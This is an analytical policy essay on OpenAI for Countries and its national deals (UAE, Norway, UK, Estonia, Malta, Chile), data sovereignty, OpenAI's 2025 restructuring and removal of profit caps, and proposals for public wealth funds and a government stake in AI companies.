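Countries, like people, can use AI without owning any of it. In January 2025 OpenAI had announced Stargate, a venture with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build AI data centers in the United States. Other governments asked for something similar, and in May OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries. It offered partner governments:

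- help with building data centers inside the country, which would support its data sovereignty, meaning its legal and practical control over data produced there
- a version of ChatGPT adapted to local language and culture
- continued work on the security and safety of the models
- a national fund for start-ups, with money from OpenAI and local investors.

In return, partners would invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase, all in coordination with the US government.

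OpenAI said the program would spread "democratic AI," which it defined as AI that protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles. It gave three examples: people are free to choose how they work with AI, governments do not use AI to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*, when OpenAI advised the US government on export controls, it counted every country except China and a few Chinese allies as democratically aligned.

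OpenAI's short paper on security shows what the United States would get. Its three principles are to extend America's lead in AI, to build an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI," and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. Partners could therefore have good data centers but not the best ones. OpenAI would also have to approve anyone given access to its models, and it would assess the risks of each new model before deploying it, because some might be too dangerous for some locations.

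### The first deal and the ones that followed

The first partner was the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Under a May 2025 agreement, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, Abu Dhabi would get a one-gigawatt data center, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The UAE would invest in Stargate's American sites and make ChatGPT available nationwide. OpenAI promised only access in its announcement, though the Miami Herald, citing Fortune, describes this as free ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, for every citizen.

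The data center is the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents the campus as part of a technology agreement between the two governments. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for American chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

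The war with Iran began in February 2026. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters's sources said the UAE would probably spread the rest of the campus across the country and might put some of it underground or inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still reported that the first 200 megawatts were expected in 2026.

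Eleven countries had signed up by January 2026, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported, each on different terms. Malta and Chile have joined since, which makes at least 13. These are some of the main deals:

| Country | What the plan or agreement included | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | One-gigawatt data center, investment in US Stargate sites, nationwide ChatGPT | First phase under construction, later phases being redesigned |
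| Norway | 230-megawatt data center with 100,000 AI chips by the end of 2026 | OpenAI did not conclude a deal for capacity; Microsoft is renting there |
| United Kingdom | 8,000 AI chips, later up to 31,000 | Paused in April 2026 |
| Estonia | ChatGPT Edu, a version for education, in secondary schools | Students and teachers have access |
| Malta | A free year of ChatGPT Plus after a short course on AI | Agreed in May 2026 |
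| Chile | AI in the science ministry, training for civil servants, help for start-ups | Non-binding, with details to come |

In Norway, OpenAI had welcomed the chance to be an early customer of a site owned by two other companies, but it never reached an agreement with the developer, Nscale. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more chips there. OpenAI also paused its British project, which would have put chips in north-east England. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) attributes the pause to expensive electricity and uncertainty over copyright rules. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) adds that OpenAI was reining in its spending before a planned stock-market listing.

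OpenAI was still expanding in the United States. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that it leased a ten-gigawatt campus there in August 2026. That is ten times the planned size of Stargate UAE.

Abroad, the program has shifted from building data centers toward getting people to use AI. The new initiatives that Osborne announced in January 2026 cover education, health, skills and disaster response. The first education partners included Greece, Jordan, Slovakia, Kazakhstan and Italy's association of university rectors. There are exceptions, such as OpenAI for India, in which OpenAI is working with the Tata Group on "sovereign" infrastructure (OpenAI, 2026). The Chilean deal is typical of the lighter agreements. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that it commits nobody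 to invest or buy anything, and that start-ups would get advice and mentoring.

Malta has come closest to trying a compute budget. Everyone who takes the course gets the same allotment of AI, whatever they earn. However, the allotment is a one-year subscription to one company's product rather than a stock of tokens that people can trade.

### Whose democracy, and whose data?

The UAE is a federation of monarchies where political parties are illegal. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, its national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's aim of preventing governments from using AI to amass control. In a 2026 paper on national security, OpenAI wrote that accountable democratic institutions, not "regimes unaccountable to their populations," should decide how governments use AI. That November, Altman signed four more agreements in Abu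 Dhabi, on subjects from government permits to the investments of Mubadala, a state-owned fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*).

OpenAI says in its policy on adapting ChatGPT to different countries that its "red-line principles" on safety and human rights cover every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries. These rules could stop a model from helping with some abuses, but they cannot make a government answer to voters, and outsiders would struggle to check how a security service uses the system.

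A country can lack sovereignty over its data even when the data center is inside its borders. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities with a valid legal order can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. OpenAI says that local data centers help countries use their data in a private and compliant way. That is partly true, since local storage can satisfy local privacy law and keep systems running if an undersea cable fails. Protection from American courts depends more on who controls the data, so a country is safer if a local operator runs the servers and holds the encryption keys.

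OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a better answer. OpenAI added them to OpenAI for Countries in August 2025, as *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) describes. A ministry that runs such a model on its own machines does not have to send OpenAI any data, and OpenAI cannot switch the model off. This also reduces dependence on one supplier, but only for work that the smaller models can do. For the strongest models, a partner still depends on OpenAI's decisions and on American export rules. Norway shows that a country can keep its data center when OpenAI drops out, because another company can rent it, but a school system built around ChatGPT would be harder to move to another supplier.

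OpenAI has been open about the American interest in these deals. The Decoder interpreted the program as cooperation under US leadership, with no aim of making Europe independent. A US Commerce Department program that promotes American AI abroad supports the Chilean agreement, and OpenAI is an "anchor partner" in that program. The UAE gains some ownership through its deal because it is investing in American data centers. Chile and Malta get use of the technology without a stake in it. Most Emiratis also get use of it, but they have a stake only through their government.

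OpenAI's broadest defense is that the alternative is authoritarian AI, mainly China's, and that countries building on someone else's technology should have a democratic option. This argument is strongest for the UAE, which had Chinese ties and agreed to give them up. It is weaker for Norway, where the alternative to OpenAI was Microsoft. Countries can also mix suppliers, or run downloadable models from China, Europe or America on their own computers. A Chinese model may carry Chinese censorship, but running it locally keeps the data from going to China. A government worried mainly about foreign control might reasonably prefer that to a closed American service. OpenAI can address that worry better by offering its open-weight models than by warning about China.

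## Shares in AI companies for the public, 2025 to 2026

The deals abroad mostly let people use AI without changing who owned it. When OpenAI changed its ownership structure in October 2025, it dropped an earlier promise to share its profits.

### The end of the profit cap

When OpenAI took on investors in 2019, it capped their profits and promised everything above the caps to its nonprofit. With a cap of 100 times the money invested, someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote at the time that if OpenAI succeeded, it would create far more value than any existing company, and "all but a fraction is returned to the world," as quoted in Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism.

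The new structure has no caps. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the business is now a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of it, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers.

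The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, puts the nonprofit's earlier stake at about 2 percent plus all profits above the caps. The nonprofit exchanged this for an ordinary stake of about 26 percent and a warrant. If the caps added up to $1 trillion, a purely illustrative figure, the old rules would be the better deal for the nonprofit once OpenAI's lifetime payouts passed roughly $1.35 trillion. With payouts of $500 billion, the nonprofit would get very little under the old rules and $130 billion under the new ones. With payouts of $10 trillion, it would get about $9 trillion under the old rules and $2.6 trillion plus the warrant under the new ones.

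The Foundation therefore does better than under the old caps if OpenAI becomes an ordinary very large company, and worse if OpenAI makes the extreme profits that the 2019 promise was about. Obsolete describes a speculative scenario in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. The old caps would have sent most of that to the nonprofit, while a 26 percent stake would be worth about $8 trillion.

Altman said caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) This isn't a very convincing reason to remove them, because if competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, returns will never reach the caps, so investors lose nothing by keeping them. OpenAI also had a more practical reason. It told California's attorney general that its nonprofit governance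 had put off many potential investors.

The restructuring went ahead only because the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose it. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." Her office hired a financial adviser to study the deal. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is based on the deal being financially "fair or reasonable" to the nonprofit. Neither document mentions the caps.

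Both officials won more concessions on control than on money. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. The company's directors may not consider profit when deciding questions of safety. But at first all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the people with the power to replace the company's directors were mostly those same directors. OpenAI agreed that a second Foundation director would be off the company's board within a year.

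The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so the public owns none of its shares and receives no dividend. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the Foundation would begin with $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks. The Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* adds a program to help workers through the transition and to support new ways of sharing AI's gains.

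### The April 2026 paper

At the investment company BlackRock's conference in Washington on March 11, 2026, Altman said that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labor and capital, and that this changes "if it's hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU," the kind of chip that runs AI. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying of the remedy, "I don't think anyone knows what to do," though five years earlier he had proposed a tax rate and a yearly payment in dollars.

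Less than four weeks later, OpenAI suggested possible remedies in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). It described them as "intentionally early and exploratory" ideas to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them.

OpenAI's proposal closest to the 2021 plan is a public wealth fund, a state-run investment fund whose returns go to citizens, like Alaska's oil-funded one. *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, by Gardels, reproduces OpenAI's passage on the fund. Every citizen would have a stake, including people with no investments of their own. The fund could buy long-term assets in AI companies and other businesses that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left governments and AI companies to settle who should pay into it.

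How a public fund gets its shares matters more than any other detail because it determines who pays. If the government buys shares at the market price, taxpayers pay for them and gain only if the shares later do better than other uses of the money. If companies donate shares, their existing owners pay. The American Equity Fund would have required companies by law to hand over shares every year. The fund in the April paper could use any of these methods, and the proposal includes no tax rate, expected payment or rule on whether people could sell their stake.

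OpenAI worried that AI would shrink the wages that pay for programs such as Social Security. According to CFO Dive, it suggested higher taxes on "capital gains at the top," on corporate income or on sustained profits from AI, and perhaps "taxes related to automated labor." Companies that kept and retrained workers would get tax credits. OpenAI gave no tax rates. Altman thought in 2021 that profits were too easy to hide, but the April list includes taxes on them. It omits a tax on land, which would have supplied over a third of the 2021 payout.

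The proposal on working hours is more concrete. Employers and unions would test a 32-hour week at full pay and make it permanent if output held up. Someone who now works 40 hours would have to produce 25 percent more per hour. Workers would get part of AI's gains as free time, without any new tax or fund, but only if they still had jobs. For those who lose their jobs, The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* describes benefits that would expand automatically when measures of job-market disruption passed set levels.

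OpenAI also wants access to AI to spread as literacy and electricity did, with free or cheap options. It calls this a "Right to AI" in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*. The right does not include unrestricted use of the most advanced systems. OpenAI did not say how much AI each person should get, whereas Altman's compute budget, despite its problems, specified a number of tokens.

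OpenAI told people to treat the paper as the start of a discussion, and it funded some of it. OpenAI received more than 400 responses, and in August its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects.

### Five percent for the government

Reports appeared in June that OpenAI was discussing public ownership with the Trump administration. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) said the talks were at an early stage and political pressure on the company was rising. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, OpenAI had been talking to White House officials for more than a year about donating between 1 and 5 percent of its equity to a public wealth fund.

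So the AI companies' owners would fund the plan. It also involved asking rivals to match OpenAI's stake. The plan might need an act of Congress, because the government can generally spend money, including on checks to citizens, only as Congress has authorized. By early December there was still no public sign that any shares had been transferred.

Two other proposals came from outside the talks. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time public stake of 50 percent, ten times the most that OpenAI had reportedly offered. In October, Anthropic announced a fund seeded with 5 percent of its own shares, without waiting for the federal government to act.

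Even a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth little per person if the whole country shared it. CFO Dive reports that investors valued the company at $852 billion in the funding round it completed around the start of April. Five percent of that is $42.6 billion, or about $158 for each of some 270 million American adults. This would be a one-time gain, whereas the 2021 plan was meant to pay each adult about $13,500 every year.

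A fund meant to last would keep its shares and pay out only a return on them. The last column below assumes a yearly payout of 4 percent of the fund's value. The $5 trillion for a group of AI companies is an illustrative round number.

| Public stake | Value of the fund | If paid out once, per adult | If kept, per adult each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $8.5 billion | $32 | $1 |
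| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $158 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI after a tenfold rise | $426 billion | $1,578 | $63 |
| 5% of AI companies worth $5 trillion | $250 billion | $926 | $37 |
| 50% of AI companies worth $5 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $9,259 | $370 |

Rising share prices and the inclusion of more companies both increase the payout, but nothing in the table comes near the 2021 figure. A single gift of 5 percent would pay every adult $13,500 only if the companies giving it were worth about $73 trillion. In 2021, Altman estimated that all American companies together were worth $50 trillion. His plan produced large payouts by taxing nearly the whole economy, including land, every year.

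The $852 billion valuation also comes from a private sale, and a fund trying to sell a large stake might get less. OpenAI was spending heavily and could not be relied on for dividends, so a fund that held only its shares would have to sell some of them to pay anyone.

### Is it a real start?

The most charitable reading of the 5 percent proposal is that it is a first step toward shared ownership. The Irish Times reports that Altman considers a financial stake for the public the best way to share AI's gains, which is close to what he argued in 2021. Enlarging an existing fund would be easier than having Congress design one in the middle of a crisis. Adults might also come to expect a share of AI's profits, as Alaskans expect their oil money.

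There are two reasons to discount this. The 2021 tax would have collected 5 percent of OpenAI in two years and then continued, while a donation could easily happen only once. Also, if OpenAI issued new shares for the gift, it would dilute every existing owner. The Foundation, with its 26 percent stake, would bear about a quarter of the cost, so part of the public's new stake would come from a charity that is already supposed to benefit everyone.

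Futurism objects that a wealth fund ties people's welfare to the booms and busts of the tech industry, and that the government could instead expand tested programs such as unemployment insurance. The fund proposed in the April paper partly meets this objection because it would also invest in companies outside AI. A fund of donated OpenAI shares would have to sell many of them to diversify. It would also do badly if AI fell short of expectations, although in that case fewer people would have lost their jobs to AI.

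### Regulation and rescue

Other critics think the proposals distract from regulation. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports the charge that the April paper is a cover for "regulatory nihilism." Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* calls the paper marketing in the form of policy, and points to a section on entrepreneurs that mentions no role for state or federal government.

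The word "nihilism" is too strong, since the April paper calls for audits of the most powerful models. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois by name, and wants a federal body to test the most capable models. It also wants a federal law to override state laws on the same risks, which would help the company if the federal law turned out weaker.

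The critics have a better case on money. The agenda names particular bills on safety, but mentions "tax modernization" and "public wealth funds" only as part of a more ambitious program to work out with policymakers. OpenAI's reply that these are early ideas was reasonable in April. It would be more persuasive now if the company endorsed a specific tax it would have to pay.

A more suspicious reading, to which I would give little weight, is that OpenAI wants the government as an owner so that the government will rescue it. The company does need a lot of money, and in October 2025 Obsolete cited a projection that it would burn through $115 billion by 2029. But the reported plan is a donation, so it would not bring OpenAI any public money or oblige anyone to provide it. The stake might still make a rescue more likely, because no president would want a fund that belongs to every citizen to collapse.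 Even without the stake, though, OpenAI's failure could hurt the stock market badly enough to tempt a government to step in.

The conflict of interest is a more serious problem. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, asks how a government would regulate a company it partly owns. If a new safety rule cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the fund would lose about $4.3 billion, or only $16 per adult. Voters would have little reason to oppose the rule, but officials who had promised a growing fund might. The government also buys AI and decides which models companies may export, so a stake in OpenAI alone would give it a reason to favor OpenAI. Matching stakes in rivals would remove most of that favoritism, but would give the government a reason to regulate the whole industry less strictly.

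An independent manager and a limit on how much the fund can hold of any one company would reduce the conflict. Those protections have to be in the law that sets up the fund, which is a good reason to want an act of Congress even if lawyers find a way to create the fund without one.

### Taxing AI, and voting on it

Many economists who want to tax the gains from AI would rather not tax AI itself. Suppose a company can process a batch of insurance claims with clerks for $100 or with AI for $80. A $30 tax on the AI makes the clerks cheaper, so the company uses them. The government collects nothing, and the work costs $20 more. A tax on the owners' spending leaves the company free to choose the cheaper method, and the government collects part of the owners' gain when they spend it.

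This counts against the "taxes related to automated labor" in the April paper, as does Gale's point that a robot is hard to define. Korinek and Lockwood would also leave direct taxes on AI for later. Someone who mainly wants to slow job losses might accept the waste, but taxing automated labor is an inefficient way to raise money for everyone.

A one-time transfer of shares avoids the problem in theory, because it applies to companies that investors have already built and does not make AI more expensive to use. In practice, investors would wonder whether the government might do it again. They would worry much more after a compulsory transfer of 50 percent than after a donation of 5 percent, and some would invest less.

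People on the left who favor a larger stake argue that the public should have votes as well as dividends. A citizen who receives $6 a year has no more say than before in which models a company releases or which jobs it tries to automate. But people on the left disagree about who would cast those votes. The economist Dean Baker calls using an AI wealth fund to steer industry "about as wrongheaded as it gets", and his first objection is to giving Donald Trump voting shares. Citizens could elect the fund's managers directly, or a panel chosen by lot could instruct them, but either would take time to set up.

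OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that concentrated power makes societies fragile, and lists public oversight among the things a good future needs. But OpenAI's own structure makes votes hard to share. The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI's directors, so even a 50 percent stake in ordinary shares would not let the public choose any of them. The Foundation could agree to give up some of that power, after giving California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice. Otherwise Congress would have to pass a law taking control from a nonprofit whose legal duty is already to benefit humanity.
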